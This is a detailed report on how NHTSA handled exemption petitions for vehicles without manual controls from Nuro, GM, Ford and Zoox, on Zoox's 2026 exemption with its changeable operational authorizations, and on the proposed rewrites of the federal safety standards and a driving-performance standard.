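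The argument is harder to extend to an ordinary car. A version of GM's car that met the standards would have a steering wheel and pedals, and NHTSA acknowledged in 2019 that its standards already allowed a car that either software or a person could drive. GM could have proposed that car as the comparison. NHTSA would then have had to weigh the risk of a passenger grabbing the wheel against the chance of a passenger needing it. In the Nuro decision, the agency left open whether it would consider driving ability when a petition involved many more requirements.

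Nuro's exemption ran from February 11, 2020, to February 10, 2022, but its conditions apply for the life of each vehicle. Nuro had to report crashes within 24 hours, send recorded speed and braking data within another seven days, and provide a timeline of what the software had detected and done in the 30 seconds before the crash. Every 90 days it had to report its mileage, software changes, traffic violations and each time a remote operator took over. It had to keep ownership of the vehicles and be able to order the whole fleet to stop. After a cybersecurity incident that could affect safety, it needed NHTSA's approval to resume operations. NHTSA itself did not limit which streets the vehicles could use, or the hours or weather in which they could drive.

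When NHTSA announced the decision, Transportation Secretary Elaine Chao said that mirrors and a windshield "no longer make sense" on such a vehicle. The exemption was the agency's first for the commercial use of an automated vehicle, and the decision took almost 16 months.

### The petitions that never got a decision

GM's 2018 petition covered a version of its electric Chevrolet Bolt without a steering wheel, pedals or manual gear selector, which GM planned to run in its own ride service. GM called "exemption" a misnomer because it intended to meet the safety purpose of all 16 standards in the petition by other means. It applied under the provisions for new safety features and low-emission vehicles. It proposed to test versions of the car with ordinary controls to show that the brakes and stability control worked. NHTSA noted that the petition did not include several of the planned tests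 and presumed that GM had not yet done them.

The car would also change after NHTSA approved it. GM planned to start at low speed, in daylight and good weather, on streets with one lane in each direction. It expected to raise the cars' maximum speed and start driving in rain and snow during the exemption. NHTSA was concerned that the record from the first two years might not predict how safe the cars would be later.

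The agency warned that a lack of real-world data could cause "lengthy delays and even non-approval." This was partly circular, since a company could need experience on the road to get permission to drive there. GM could still collect some data without an exemption. A 2015 law lets established manufacturers test noncompliant vehicles on public roads without one, although they may still need one to carry the public. GM could also have gathered evidence about its software in cars that kept their steering wheels.

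NHTSA suggested that it could avoid a stalemate by relying on other kinds of evidence and approving a very small number of vehicles under tight restrictions, or by denying petitions when applicants failed to answer its questions by a deadline. It did neither for GM, which withdrew its petition in 2020, as Shepardson reported for Reuters in *US Agency Streamlining Self-Driving Car Exemption Reviews*.

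Ford petitioned in July 2021 to exempt vehicles that would not meet parts of seven standards, including those on controls, lighting and rear visibility, according to NHTSA's *Ford Motor Company* notice. Ford withdrew the petition in 2023, citing its 2022 decision to close Argo AI, its self-driving venture.

GM's second petition was for the Cruise Origin, a shuttle with sliding doors, two rows of seats facing each other and no manual controls. Cruise, GM's majority-owned robotaxi company, would own and run the fleet. GM applied on the low-emission and equal-safety bases and originally listed nine standards, but NHTSA considered three of the requests unnecessary after it changed its occupant-protection rules in March 2022. The remaining requests concerned windshield wipers, mirrors, sun visors, hand-operated light switches, the gear display and a seat belt warning linked to the ignition. GM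 did not list the brake standard that had been a problem for Google, probably because it covers vehicles rated at up to 3,500 kilograms fully loaded and the Origin was rated at 3,640.

NHTSA (2022) extended the comment period on the Origin after five requests for more time. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2022), a carmakers' trade group, commented on the Ford and GM petitions in a single letter that September. NHTSA had suggested applying Nuro's conditions to the Origin, and probably adding others because the vehicle would carry passengers and travel faster than 25 miles per hour. GM withdrew its petition in October 2024, 32 months after filing it and a year after a Cruise robotaxi seriously injured a pedestrian.

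### The 2018 rule to speed up petitions

NHTSA had already tried to speed up the process. In December 2018, it issued a rule ending the requirement that it decide a petition was complete before publishing a summary for public comment. The agency said the change would also make the process more transparent.

The Center for Auto Safety (2019) argued that NHTSA had acted unlawfully. The group said that because NHTSA had received adverse comments in time, the agency had to withdraw the rule and suspend all exemption proceedings until it had properly consulted the public. NHTSA nevertheless went on to grant Nuro's petition.

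The rule probably helped get GM's first petition published. The petition had been waiting for about 11 months when NHTSA issued the rule, and the agency published the petition 12 weeks later despite the missing tests. It published Nuro's petition on the same day, five months after Nuro filed it. But the benefit did not last. Under the new procedure, Ford waited a year for publication, and GM's Origin petition took five months.

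The rule also did not speed up decisions after publication, when NHTSA still had to find that a vehicle was safe enough. Nuro waited nearly 11 months after publication for its answer, and GM's Origin petition was still pending after 27 months. Publishing an incomplete petition lets the public see it earlier, but the applicant still has to supply the missing evidence. Under its current guidance, NHTSA can announce that it has received a petition and postpone public comments until it has more information.

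### Why the agency did not decide

In July 2026, NHTSA said its reviews of automated vehicles had been slow because applications needed extensive follow-up and because the agency had tried to write a single set of conditions for the whole life of vehicles whose abilities would change.

Important tests were missing from the record of GM's first petition, which supports the point about follow-up. But applicants had little guidance on what to submit, and NHTSA's questions in 2019 show that it did not yet know what evidence it needed. Follow-up also didn't always help. NHTSA discussed the vehicle and its operations with Nuro twice in 2019 and said it learned nothing new that was relevant to the petition.

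Fixed conditions are a less convincing explanation. They did suit a car like GM's badly. Conditions written for quiet streets in daylight would soon be out of date, and conditions covering every later use would require NHTSA to judge abilities the car did not yet have. But the agency could have written conditions that changed over time. It suggested relaxing restrictions gradually in its 2019 and 2022 notices. In June 2025 it adopted changeable conditions as part of a reform it expected to cut reviews from years to months, according to Automotive Dive. In 2026 it acknowledged that the statute had never required fixed terms.

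Two of the petitions ended because the companies changed their plans. Ford no longer had Argo AI, and GM was retreating from robotaxis after the Cruise crash. These changes do not explain why the petitions had gone undecided for so long. GM's Origin petition had already been pending for more than 19 months when the crash happened. The wait may itself have made the projects harder to justify, because neither company knew when it would be allowed to put the vehicles into service.

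NHTSA decided Nuro's petition but not GM's or Ford's, and the best explanation is that there was no agreed way to evaluate driving software. Nuro's was the only petition for which the agency could leave the software out of its safety finding. The comparison is not conclusive, because Nuro's vehicle was also slower, carried nobody and needed relief from far fewer requirements. But even with faster paperwork or more flexible conditions, NHTSA would still have had no accepted measure of how well GM's software drove. The agency did not announce work on a federal standard for driving performance until March 2026, 17 months after GM withdrew the Origin petition.

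## Zoox's 2026 exemption and its changeable conditions

On July 30, 2026, NHTSA announced that Zoox could charge for rides in a car with no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. It was the agency's first Part 555 exemption for a passenger vehicle without manual controls. NHTSA still had no accepted way to measure how well software drives, which is probably why it never decided GM's and Ford's petitions. With Zoox, it avoided this problem by limiting its safety finding to the vehicle's equipment. It also reserved the power to change the fleet's operating conditions without amending the exemption.

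### 342 days from application to grant

Zoox applied for a Part 555 exemption on August 22, 2025, 18 days after it received the demonstration exemption that ended the investigation into its self-certification. It could already carry the public for free, but it needed the new exemption to charge fares. NHTSA announced the application on September 25 in *Zoox, Inc* (2025) and put off public comment until it had done an initial review.

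During the review, the agency asked Zoox for more information about the vehicle's design, software and operations. Zoox replied in January 2026 and also supplied an owner's manual, an emergency response guide and training material for first responders. NHTSA's *Zoox* (2026) opened a 30-day comment period on March 11, and the agency announced the grant 141 days later.

Nearly half of the 342 days fell between the notice of receipt and the request for comments. In June 2025, NHTSA had promised to reduce this kind of follow-up by telling applicants what to submit, but it published that guidance only on the day it announced Zoox's grant.

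In its decision, NHTSA (2026) made the exemption effective from July 31, 2026, through July 31, 2028, and exempted the vehicle from parts of eight standards. Five of them cover seeing, lighting and stopping:

- No. 103, windshield defrosting and defogging
- No. 104, windshield wiping and washing
- No. 108, lamps and reflectors
- No. 111, rear visibility
- No. 135, brakes

The other three protect the people inside:

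- No. 201, occupant protection in interior impacts
- No. 205, glazing (window glass)
- No. 208, occupant protection in crashes

The exemption covers crash-protection standards Nos. 201 and 208, but the conflict with them probably concerns sun visors and warning labels, which NHTSA plans to update, according to its *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*. The agency has proposed or announced changes to all eight standards except the one on glass, which matters to passengers whoever is driving.

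Zoox may build up to 2,500 vehicles in each of the exemption's two years but may not sell any to the public, Carrier Management (2026) reported. It also needs state and local approval to charge fares. It began charging in Las Vegas in August, according to Axios' *How Zoox decided its robotaxi was safe* (2026). *Amazon's Zoox wins federal clearance to deploy paid robotaxis without steering wheels* (Tolomia, 2026) noted that Zoox still lacked permits it needed in California when NHTSA granted the exemption.

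### Brakes, mirrors and wipers

Zoox applied only on the equal-safety basis. Because its vehicle is electric, it could probably also have used the low-emission basis, which Nuro and GM used and which allows some loss of safety. The equal-safety test refers to selling a vehicle, which Zoox does not do, but NHTSA interprets "sale" to include running vehicles commercially.

NHTSA wrote that no performance requirements exist for an automated driving system that replaces a human driver. It added that it "has no authority to require a higher level of safety performance" when deciding whether to grant an exemption, according to Axios' *Zoox's regulatory win is a win for Tesla, too* (2026). NHTSA therefore based its decision on a comparison of the vehicle's equipment, not of how well the vehicle drives.

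This approach works best for brakes. The Zoox has brakes but no pedal, so the test, in Axios' example, is whether it stops in the same distance as a car with a pedal, or a shorter one. That can be measured on a track. In its guidance, NHTSA asks applicants for the hardest braking the software can command, the shortest distance in which the vehicle can stop from its top operating speed, and a description of any backup brakes. These figures matter more for the Zoox, which can reach 75 miles per hour, than they did for Nuro's 25-mile-per-hour delivery vehicle. But they don't show whether the software will detect a cyclist in time to brake.

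The comparison is simple for mirrors. A compliant version of Zoox's vehicle with the same software would have mirrors that nobody looked in, so removing them does not reduce safety. NHTSA concluded essentially the same about Nuro in 2020. The vehicle still has to detect what is behind it, and poor cameras could make it dangerous. That risk does not affect the finding, because it would be the same in the version with mirrors.

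Wipers and defrosters are a harder case. NHTSA describes them as systems meant to give visibility to "a person driving the vehicle", and a passenger doesn't need a clear view of the road. But rain and frost can also obscure a camera, and a standard written for windshields doesn't test whether the software can still detect the vehicle's surroundings. NHTSA instead addressed weather in the operating conditions, which bar the vehicles from driving when it is bad.

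Jonathan Morrison, NHTSA's administrator, similarly told Reuters that the Zoox vehicle's systems outperformed the corresponding requirements for a compliant vehicle, but that NHTSA still wanted to make sure the software would "operate appropriately".

That concern was reasonable, because Zoox had just recalled all 105 of its vehicles in July 2026 over software that might not detect heavy smoke. A Zoox with a pedal, mirrors and wipers would have had the same fault, so the fault did not affect whether the exempted vehicle was as safe as a compliant one.

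In the Nuro decision, NHTSA had left open whether it would consider driving ability in a broader petition. Zoox needed relief from parts of eight standards for a vehicle that carries people at highway speed, and NHTSA still kept driving ability out of the comparison. Excluding it removed the obstacle that had held up the earlier petitions, but largely left Zoox to judge its own software. Axios noted that without a federal performance standard, developers mostly decide for themselves when their cars are safe enough.

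### The objections and NHTSA's answer

NHTSA (2026) received 120 comments on the application. The R Street Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, supported it and argued that the standards assume a human operator. The American Council of the Blind (2026), whose members stand to benefit from cars that need no driver, also supported it.

The Transportation Trades Department, an AFL-CIO group that represents transportation unions, took the opposite view. The title of its 2026 letter, *Zoox Must Adhere to National Roadway Safety Standards*, indicates that it wanted Zoox held to the existing rules. After the grant, Cathy Chase, president of Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, told Axios that the government seemed to be favoring mass deployment when "there's no evidence yet" that automated vehicles are safe.

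NHTSA answers this kind of objection mainly with its statement about its authority, but that statement covers less than Chase asked for. She wanted evidence that the cars drive safely. NHTSA found that they are as safe as they would be with the missing equipment, which could also be true of a car that drives badly.

NHTSA's reading of the equal-safety test is sound. Congress required a safety level "at least equal" to that of nonexempt vehicles, so the agency can't demand a higher one under that test. It is less clear that the same limit applies to the separate finding that an exemption is in the public interest. NHTSA has wide discretion on that finding, and it invited comments on jobs and wheelchair access when considering GM's Cruise Origin. If it can weigh those, it can presumably also weigh evidence that a company's software runs red lights.

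The agency's guidance supports this view. NHTSA suggests that applicants send details of their software, partly to help it decide whether an exemption would be in the public interest. These details include past testing, deaths and injuries, the company's safety case (its structured argument that the system is safe enough) and any circumstances in which the software may break traffic law. But an application can be formally complete without them.

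The Zoox decision hurts Tesla more than it helps on its main legal difficulty, the missing brake pedal. NHTSA exempted Zoox from part of the brake standard, which would have been unnecessary if the pedal requirement did not apply to a car without a pedal. Rob Grant, a former executive at the robotaxi company Cruise, thought the decision would help Tesla because NHTSA had now put on record that software performance is not central to meeting the standards, and he is right about the software.

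### Two documents instead of one

In earlier exemptions with conditions, NHTSA wrote a single set that lasted for the life of each vehicle. For Zoox, it split the conditions between two documents. The decision in the Federal Register contains a permanent condition that keeps the vehicles under NHTSA's oversight. A separate operational authorization sets out how and where they may run.

NHTSA's new procedure works as follows:

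1. The agency discusses possible conditions with the company before it grants the exemption.
2. It issues the first authorization together with the grant, and the company can start commercial service immediately.
3. When the company wants to add a city or a new capability, it asks for a modified authorization.
4. NHTSA puts each authorization in the public docket as it issues it.

The agency can also modify, suspend or revoke the authorization at its discretion, without a request from the company, according to *NHTSA Signals Flexible Approach to AV Regulation*, a summary of the grant by the law firm Baker Donelson.

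The legal basis for changing the conditions is the statute, which allows NHTSA to grant exemptions "on terms the Secretary considers appropriate." The agency reasons that nothing in those words requires the terms to stay the same. That reading is plausible, and the exemption's structure makes it easier to defend because the condition in the grant never changes. It requires only that Zoox comply with whichever authorization is current.

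The first authorization requires Zoox to have trained remote assistants available at all times. All remote operators must be in the United States. The vehicles may not run in adverse weather, and children under eight may not ride alone. Zoox must publish maps of where the vehicles operate.

Most of the remaining terms require Zoox to give NHTSA information. The company must tell the agency about major software and hardware releases. Every month it must report events such as lane departures, traffic citations and disengagements, in which the software stops driving. After an incident, it must provide crash data, video and police reports by set deadlines. It must also report when a vehicle stops in an inappropriate place on the road. NHTSA wants this information partly to help it write a national standard for automated driving, Baker Donelson explained. The reports also give the agency some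 of the evidence it lacked when it granted the exemption.

Several of these terms resemble the ones NHTSA gave Nuro in 2020.

| Condition | Nuro, 2020 | Zoox, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Routine reports | Every 90 days | Every month |
| Weather | No federal limit | No driving in adverse weather |
| Ownership | Nuro keeps the vehicles | No sales to the public |
| Emergency stop | Nuro must be able to stop the whole fleet | Every vehicle must stop if ordered to because of an imminent safety risk |
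| Changing the conditions | One set for the life of the vehicle | NHTSA can issue a new authorization |

The last row is the most important. An operational authorization would have suited the car in GM's first petition, because GM planned to relax the car's speed and weather limits over time. NHTSA could have allowed the car on the quiet streets where GM wanted to start, then waited for results before considering higher speeds, rain or snow.

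The arrangement also makes it easier to restrict a fleet. To terminate or modify the exemption itself, NHTSA must publish a notice and find either that the exemption no longer serves the public interest and the purposes of the Safety Act, or that the company obtained it with false or misleading information. NHTSA could keep every vehicle off the road without those steps by suspending the authorization. Morrison told Reuters that NHTSA could withdraw the exemption over serious safety failures, but an agency that sees a problem in one city or in heavy fog will more often want to limit the service than end it.

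The public has less influence over the authorization than over the exemption. In March 2026, NHTSA asked what types of terms it should impose and said it might change some of them later by letter, but it did not offer a draft authorization for comment. The guidance provides for discussions with the applicant, with the aim of "not unduly burdening" it, and for publication once an authorization is final. It does not provide for comments on changes. A member of the public can petition NHTSA to modify or terminate the whole exemption, but this is a clumsy way to object to a single change, such as allowing night driving in one new city.

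This matters most when NHTSA loosens the terms. If it suspends a fleet after a crash, there is a good case for acting first and explaining later, because a delay could lead to deaths. Letting the vehicles drive in snow is rarely so urgent. NHTSA could publish the evidence for a major expansion and take comments for two weeks without much delay.

### The research and demonstration exemptions

NHTSA based the operational authorizations partly on its experience with a smaller program under section 30114 of the Safety Act, which allows it to exempt vehicles for research, investigations, demonstrations, training, competitive racing, show and display. NHTSA usually asks an applicant several rounds of questions before replying with a letter that contains any conditions. Unlike a Part 555 exemption on the equal-safety basis, a section 30114 exemption does not require NHTSA to find that the vehicle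 is as safe as a compliant one.

Companies increasingly used this route for automated vehicles. NHTSA exempted 347 imported automated vehicles from 2016 through 2024, an average of about 39 a year. It exempted more than 110 in 2025, bringing the total to more than 460. By then, more than 40 applicants had used the exemptions in over 130 cities.

For years NHTSA offered these exemptions only for imported vehicles, because its regulations for the program covered nothing else. A company could get permission by letter for prototypes it built abroad but not for those it built in the United States. On April 24, 2025, the agency's chief counsel announced that NHTSA would also accept applications for domestic vehicles. It began doing so at once, relying directly on the statute, and is still working on a regulation to set out the procedure.

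NHTSA announced that August that Zoox had received the first exemption for American-built automated vehicles under the expanded program. Many of its terms resembled those of the later commercial exemption. Zoox's remote assistants, whom it calls "TeleGuidance tacticians", would monitor the vehicles, which could not exceed the posted speed limit. The demonstration let Zoox carry the public for a year before NHTSA decided whether it could charge fares. GM had no such experience when it filed its first petition.

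### Reforms in 2025 and 2026

NHTSA adopted changeable conditions for commercial exemptions in a letter of June 13, 2025, and applied them to petitions from then on. It issued interim written guidance in July 2026, which applicants can use while the agency takes comments. The guidance is not legally binding. Robomart, which has applied to exempt a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board, is among the first companies whose petitions NHTSA will review with the guidance in place.

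Also in July 2026, NHTSA issued an interim final rule, which can take effect before the agency considers public comments. The rule lets the administrator extend an exemption to vehicles that have already been built. This made it possible for Zoox to use its demonstration fleet of 105 vehicles in the paid service instead of building replacements.

The rule could also help Tesla. If NHTSA concludes that the roughly 1,000 Cybercabs in its audit violate the brake standard, Tesla could ask for a commercial exemption that covers them. Unlike a demonstration exemption, it would let Tesla charge for rides. Tesla would have to accept the annual limit of 2,500 vehicles and probably an operational authorization.

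NHTSA had proposed broader, voluntary oversight on January 15, 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The ADS-equipped Vehicle Safety, Transparency, and Evaluation Program (AV STEP) would have been open to companies whether or not their vehicles needed an exemption. Participants would have undergone independent assessments of their safety processes and reported regularly to NHTSA, which would have published some of the information. The agency withdrew the proposal in 2026.

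Because AV STEP was voluntary, a company with weak software could have stayed out. Zoox can't opt out of its operational authorizations without losing its exemption. But these authorizations apply only to companies that need an exemption, and whether a company needs one has little to do with how risky its driving is. Waymo runs a far larger driverless service than Zoox, but its cars have steering wheels and pedals, so there is no exemption to which NHTSA could attach conditions. NHTSA can still investigate Waymo, require crash reports and order recalls.

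NHTSA's plans to rewrite the standards would further reduce the reach of these authorizations. The agency expects that exemptions for individual vehicles "may no longer be necessary" once the rewriting is complete. The vehicles that Zoox builds under its exemption will remain subject to the conditions for life. If the new standards allow the same design, including its glass, Zoox could build later vehicles as ordinary compliant cars, and no federal authorization would limit the weather they drive in or require monthly reports to NHTSA. NHTSA would need a performance standard for the software, or some other source of authority, to replace those controls.

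## Rewriting the federal vehicle standards for cars without manual controls

Zoox's exemption limits it to 2,500 vehicles a year and expires in July 2028. A company that wants to mass-produce cars without manual controls needs NHTSA to change the standards themselves. The agency finished one rewrite, covering crash protection, in 2022. In 2026 it proposed changes to the standards on gear displays, defrosters, wipers, tire placards and brakes, but it had not finalized any of them as of that fall. A standard for how well the software drives is much further off.

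### Finding the driver in the text

In 2016 the Volpe Center, a research center within the Department of Transportation, searched the standards for explicit and implicit references to a human driver, then checked the standards against 13 concepts for automated vehicles. For automated cars of ordinary design, it found possible problems in only two standards, on rollaway prevention and on brakes. Designs that nobody inside could drive conflicted with many more.

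NHTSA began a longer study in 2017, *FMVSS Considerations for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems*, and released the fourth and last volume on December 11, 2025. Researchers at Virginia Tech wrote the reports with help from dozens of industry and safety experts. The four volumes cover 12, 18, 28 and 23 standards. NHTSA's total of 81 counts some standards more than once, because the researchers returned to brakes and stability control to work out test methods, and to several crash standards to consider unusual seating. According to the lists in NHTSA's *Notice and Request for Comment*, the study covered 63 different standards, including the one for motorcycle helmets, plus the general definitions.

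The notice identifies two difficulties: some standards refer to a driver, and some tests depend on a person's actions or on controls that a person uses. For each, the researchers drafted what NHTSA calls a technical translation, new wording that keeps the same level of safety without needing a driver.

Translating a reference to the driver can be as simple as naming another part of the car, but translating a test takes more work. In the stability control test, a machine turns the steering wheel, but the purpose is to check whether the car stops rotating soon enough once the wheel is straight again. A translated test keeps the steering pattern and the pass mark but steers the car by other means.

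NHTSA's *Removing Regulatory Barriers for Vehicles With Automated Driving Systems* (2019) considered several ways to test a car without manual controls, including programming the maneuver in advance, using an external controller, running a simulation and testing a similar car fitted with ordinary controls. Each has drawbacks. The similar car has parts that the car on sale lacks, for instance, and a simulation's accuracy depends on the manufacturer's model of its own vehicle.

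In the same notice, NHTSA said it would issue two more documents, one on crash protection and one on warning lights and indicators. The first finished rule was on crash protection.

### The 2022 rule on crash protection

NHTSA proposed its crash protection rule for cars without manual controls on March 17, 2020, and published the final version, which updated 13 standards, on March 30, 2022. Crash protection was a sensible place to start because passengers need airbags and seat belts whether or not a person is driving. The agency only had to decide which requirements applied to which seat.

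The old regulations used the steering wheel to identify where the driver sits, while the new ones define the driver's seat as a seating position with "immediate access to manually operated driving controls." A car without such controls therefore has no driver's seat, and all its seats are passenger seats. Under the proposal, the left front seat in such a car would have to meet the frontal crash requirements for passengers, according to AASHTO Journal's *NHTSA Issues Rulemaking for Autonomous Vehicle Testing*. A driver's airbag is normally in the steering wheel, so the manufacturer has to put one somewhere else. The passenger requirements also include tests with child-sized dummies, because a child may sit there.

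In 2022, NHTSA removed the occupant-protection requirements for vehicles designed to carry no people. Nuro had avoided most of these requirements in 2020 only because its delivery robot was slow and light enough to count as a low-speed vehicle. The 2022 change allows faster and heavier delivery vehicles to leave out seat belts and airbags too.

The rule also introduced the definition of manually operated driving controls, which Sidley calls the "linchpin" of the later proposals. It addressed unconventional seating less fully. According to National Law Review, one unresolved question is how to test unusual seats with crash dummies designed to face forward. This question affects vehicles like Zoox's, in which half the passengers ride backward.

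### The 2026 proposals side by side

NHTSA spent years on a single large rulemaking for the standards that help prevent crashes but did not finish it. In September 2025 it announced separate, smaller rulemakings instead. It published proposals on the gear display and on defrosters and wipers on March 16, 2026, on the tire placard on April 1, and on brakes on June 26.

| Standard | Current requirement | Proposal for cars without manual controls | Kind of change |
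|---|---|---|---|
| No. 102, gear display | The driver must be able to see the selected gear whenever the car is out of park or can be shifted | No display required | Deletes a requirement |
| Nos. 103 and 104, defrosters and wipers | Cars, multipurpose vehicles, trucks and buses must have both | Neither standard applies | Deletes a requirement |
| No. 110, tire placard | On the "driver's side" | On the left side, or another place that NHTSA approves | Renames a reference point |
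| No. 135, brake control | "activated by means of a foot control" | On-board systems must apply the brakes | Replaces one requirement with another |
| No. 135, brake warning light | "in clear view of the driver" | Visible from every seating position | Renames a reference point |
| No. 135, stopping distance | Measured from when force reaches the pedal | Measured from when the software sends the braking command | Restates a test |

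The standard already lets the gear display go dark when the ignition is in a position used only to start the engine. NHTSA would add "or in a vehicle without manually operated driving controls." The display exists to stop drivers from choosing the wrong gear and accelerating by mistake. In a driverless car the software selects the gear, and NHTSA sees no safety benefit in showing it to passengers, since the gear does not reveal what the car will do next.

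Deleting the standards for defrosters and wipers is harder to justify. NHTSA (2026) argues that neither standard serves an explicit safety need in a car that nobody drives. But the sensors still have to stay clear of ice, and passengers need to see whether a cyclist is coming before they open a door. The agency expects manufacturers to address both problems, and says failing to keep sensors clear could count as a safety defect.

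NHTSA's power to seek recalls is a weaker safeguard than the defroster standard it replaces. The defroster standard specifies a temperature, an area of the windshield and a time limit for clearing it. The version NHTSA proposes for ordinary cars, taken from a 2025 industry standard, requires the most important area to be completely clear within 30 minutes. No federal standard sets a comparable limit for a camera lens. If a manufacturer's sensors ice up, NHTSA has to find the problem, establish that it is a defect and seek a recall, possibly after a crash.

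The Virginia Tech researchers had drafted more elaborate changes to the gear display, defroster and wiper standards. Sidley's *NHTSA Proposes Amending Federal Crash Avoidance Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* suggests that NHTSA may have chosen simpler changes to finish faster. In *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) Modernization* (2026), the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, supported all the March and April proposals.

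The placard proposal is the easiest to justify because the tire information can go on either side of the car without affecting safety, as long as people can find it.

### Brakes without a pedal

The brake proposal is the most substantial. It would limit the foot-control requirement to vehicles with manual controls. Tesla's certification of the Cybercab has raised the question of whether the current requirement also covers vehicles without them, and the proposal would settle that question for future cars. Vehicles without manual controls would need on-board systems that can apply the brakes, so a design that could brake only on a signal from outside the vehicle, such as one from a remote operator, would not comply.

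The limits on stopping distance stay the same, but the test needs a new starting point for cars without a brake pedal. Testers now measure from the moment force reaches the pedal. In these cars, they would measure from the moment the automated driving system transmits its braking command, according to Crowell's *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). NHTSA considers the two starting points equivalent.

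The standard also specifies how much force testers may apply to the brake pedal, which keeps a manufacturer from passing with brakes that only a very strong driver could work. For cars without a pedal, NHTSA would use the manufacturer's own specification for the input to the brake control, which might be an electric actuator that converts the command into mechanical force. This seems reasonable, because braking would not depend on a driver's strength and the car must still stop within the required distance. However, if the manufacturer specified harder braking than its software ever commands in traffic, the test would show the brakes' capability but perhaps not how the car will use them.

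In an interview published in Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026), Morrison said NHTSA wants to keep "those same performance requirements but get rid of the design-restricting elements." Under another such change, parking brakes on all vehicles could work without friction, but they would still have to hold the vehicle for five minutes on a 20 percent slope and stay engaged by mechanical means alone.

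NHTSA's treatment of the brake warning light is less satisfactory. It tentatively concluded that passengers need the warning to decide whether and how to use the vehicle, and it asked whether a phone notification might work better. But a passenger who sees the warning during a trip needs a way to stop the car, and Sidley points out that NHTSA has not yet taken a position on how passengers should be able to do that. The agency plans to rely on its power over defects for now and address the matter later in a performance standard. It raised much the same concern with Google in 2016.

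### What the smaller rules leave undone

Splitting up the work lets NHTSA finish the easy changes without waiting for the hard ones. But a car must meet every applicable standard, so even after NHTSA changes one or two, a manufacturer still needs an exemption if its car doesn't meet the others. Zoox needed exemptions from parts of eight standards, and the proposals up to June 2026 cover only three of them.

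The lighting standard, No. 108, was among the first three rulemakings that NHTSA announced in 2025, but the agency did not release a proposal until October 2026. Sidley had predicted that it would take more time because the standard is longer and more complex. Potter's *Feds Wants Robotaxis To Use Cyan Lights To Signal Self-Driving Mode* described a draft that would adapt the standard to vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals and would let manufacturers add four to eight cyan lamps to any automated car. The lamps would light only while the software was driving and nobody was expected to watch the road.

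NHTSA also plans to update the standards on controls and displays, mirrors and rear cameras, and stability control, along with the rules on sun visors and warning labels. The mirror requirements may be easy to update, since Morrison regards it as "pretty common sense" that a car nobody drives doesn't need mirrors. The stability control standard will be harder because NHTSA has to replace the steering-wheel test.

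The economic case for the changes is plausible, but little evidence supports it. NHTSA has not calculated how much the gear-display change would save, because it can't predict how many such vehicles companies will build. It believes that without the change, manufacturers would apply for exemptions rather than install a useless display. If so, much of the saving comes from avoiding paperwork and delay.

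The main objection, which the Center for Auto Safety raised against Nuro's exemption, is that a company removing equipment such as displays or wipers should have to prove its software is an adequate substitute. Removing the equipment leaves that demand unmet, though keeping useless equipment would not improve the software. For example, the brake proposal does not cover, in NHTSA's words, "whether the vehicle's brakes are actuated appropriately given a specific driving scenario."

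### A standard for the driving itself

In December 2020, NHTSA asked the public how it might define and measure the safety of automated driving. On March 10, 2026, it announced a rulemaking to set performance requirements. The White House budget office, OMB, lists the rulemaking in the regulatory agenda at the earliest stage, with an advance notice planned for October 2026.

The agency intends to identify "behavioral competencies", the things a driverless car must be able to do, and a test for each. It would also choose measures to predict and track how each competency affects safety. The tests would account for where the software will be the sole driver, because a robotaxi confined to city streets needs different abilities from a truck on an interstate.

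Recent failures suggest some situations that new standards could test, none of which existing standards do. Claims Journal reported that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended freeway service after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, and that its cars had repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses. Morrison also criticized companies whose cars got in the way of emergency crews.

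A school bus test also shows why objectivity is a problem. NHTSA would have to specify the bus, its lights, the road, the speed of the approaching car and exactly where it must stop. Morrison wants a manufacturer to "know with certainty whether or not the vehicle meets the requirements" before selling it, which self-certification depends on. But the more exactly NHTSA specifies the test, the easier it is to tune software to pass it. A car that stops for a yellow bus on a dry, straight road may still miss one half hidden behind a truck on a wet curve. NHTSA could vary the conditions within published limits, but the manufacturer would then have to be sure of passing under every combination of them.

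An objective standard still has advantages. It would apply to Waymo and Tesla alike, whether or not a car has a steering wheel. If a car failed the test, NHTSA could order a recall without proving that the car's driving posed an unreasonable risk. The public could also compare companies on the same measure, which is difficult while each company chooses its own evidence.

The standard would also keep states from setting different ones. NHTSA wants a single national standard to end what it calls a "patchwork" of state rules, which may be why the agenda classifies a new set of requirements as deregulatory. City transportation officials have their own concerns, and NACTO's *A national AV framework must address the needs of cities* (2026) includes first responders among the interests that a national framework must serve.

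### The United Nations alternative

Other governments have taken a different approach to regulating automated vehicles. On June 24, 2026, the UN forum that harmonizes vehicle rules adopted a global technical regulation on automated driving systems and a companion UN regulation. The United States, China, Japan and Europe voted in favor. A working party had spent about five years drafting the regulations, and NHTSA led the U.S. delegation to the forum.

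The draft that NHTSA put out for comment in January 2026 sets general requirements for the driving and for the system's interaction with its users. Much of the rest concerns the manufacturer:

- It must have a safety management system, the organization and procedures through which it finds and controls risks while developing the software.
- The regulation covers the tools and environments the manufacturer uses for its own tests.
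- It must submit a safety case, which California also requires for its permits.
- It must be able to monitor the vehicles after they enter service.

A safety case can cover far more than a set of track tests. The manufacturer has to identify the hazards of its particular service, explain how it controls each one and provide evidence. A company that plans to operate in snow would have to address snow, even if no regulator had written a snow test. Monitoring the vehicles on real roads then provides a check on the manufacturer's argument.

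The weakness of a safety case is that somebody must judge its argument. The manufacturer writes it, knows the system far better than any outsider and has a financial interest in the result. Two competent assessors could read the same case and disagree. This reliance on judgment is tolerable in Europe, where an authority approves a vehicle type before sale and can ask for more evidence. It is hard to reconcile with self-certification and with the requirement that U.S. standards be objective. NHTSA could probably write an objective rule requiring a manufacturer to have a safety case, but a rule requiring the case to be good would be much harder to write objectively.

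The vote does not change American law. A country that votes for a global technical regulation must put it through its own rulemaking process but does not have to adopt it. NHTSA praised the regulation as a way for manufacturers to avoid redoing their safety work for each country. A month later, the agency described its own planned standards as the first in the world that could meet the Safety Act's "strict objectivity requirements", which implies that the UN regulation does not meet them.

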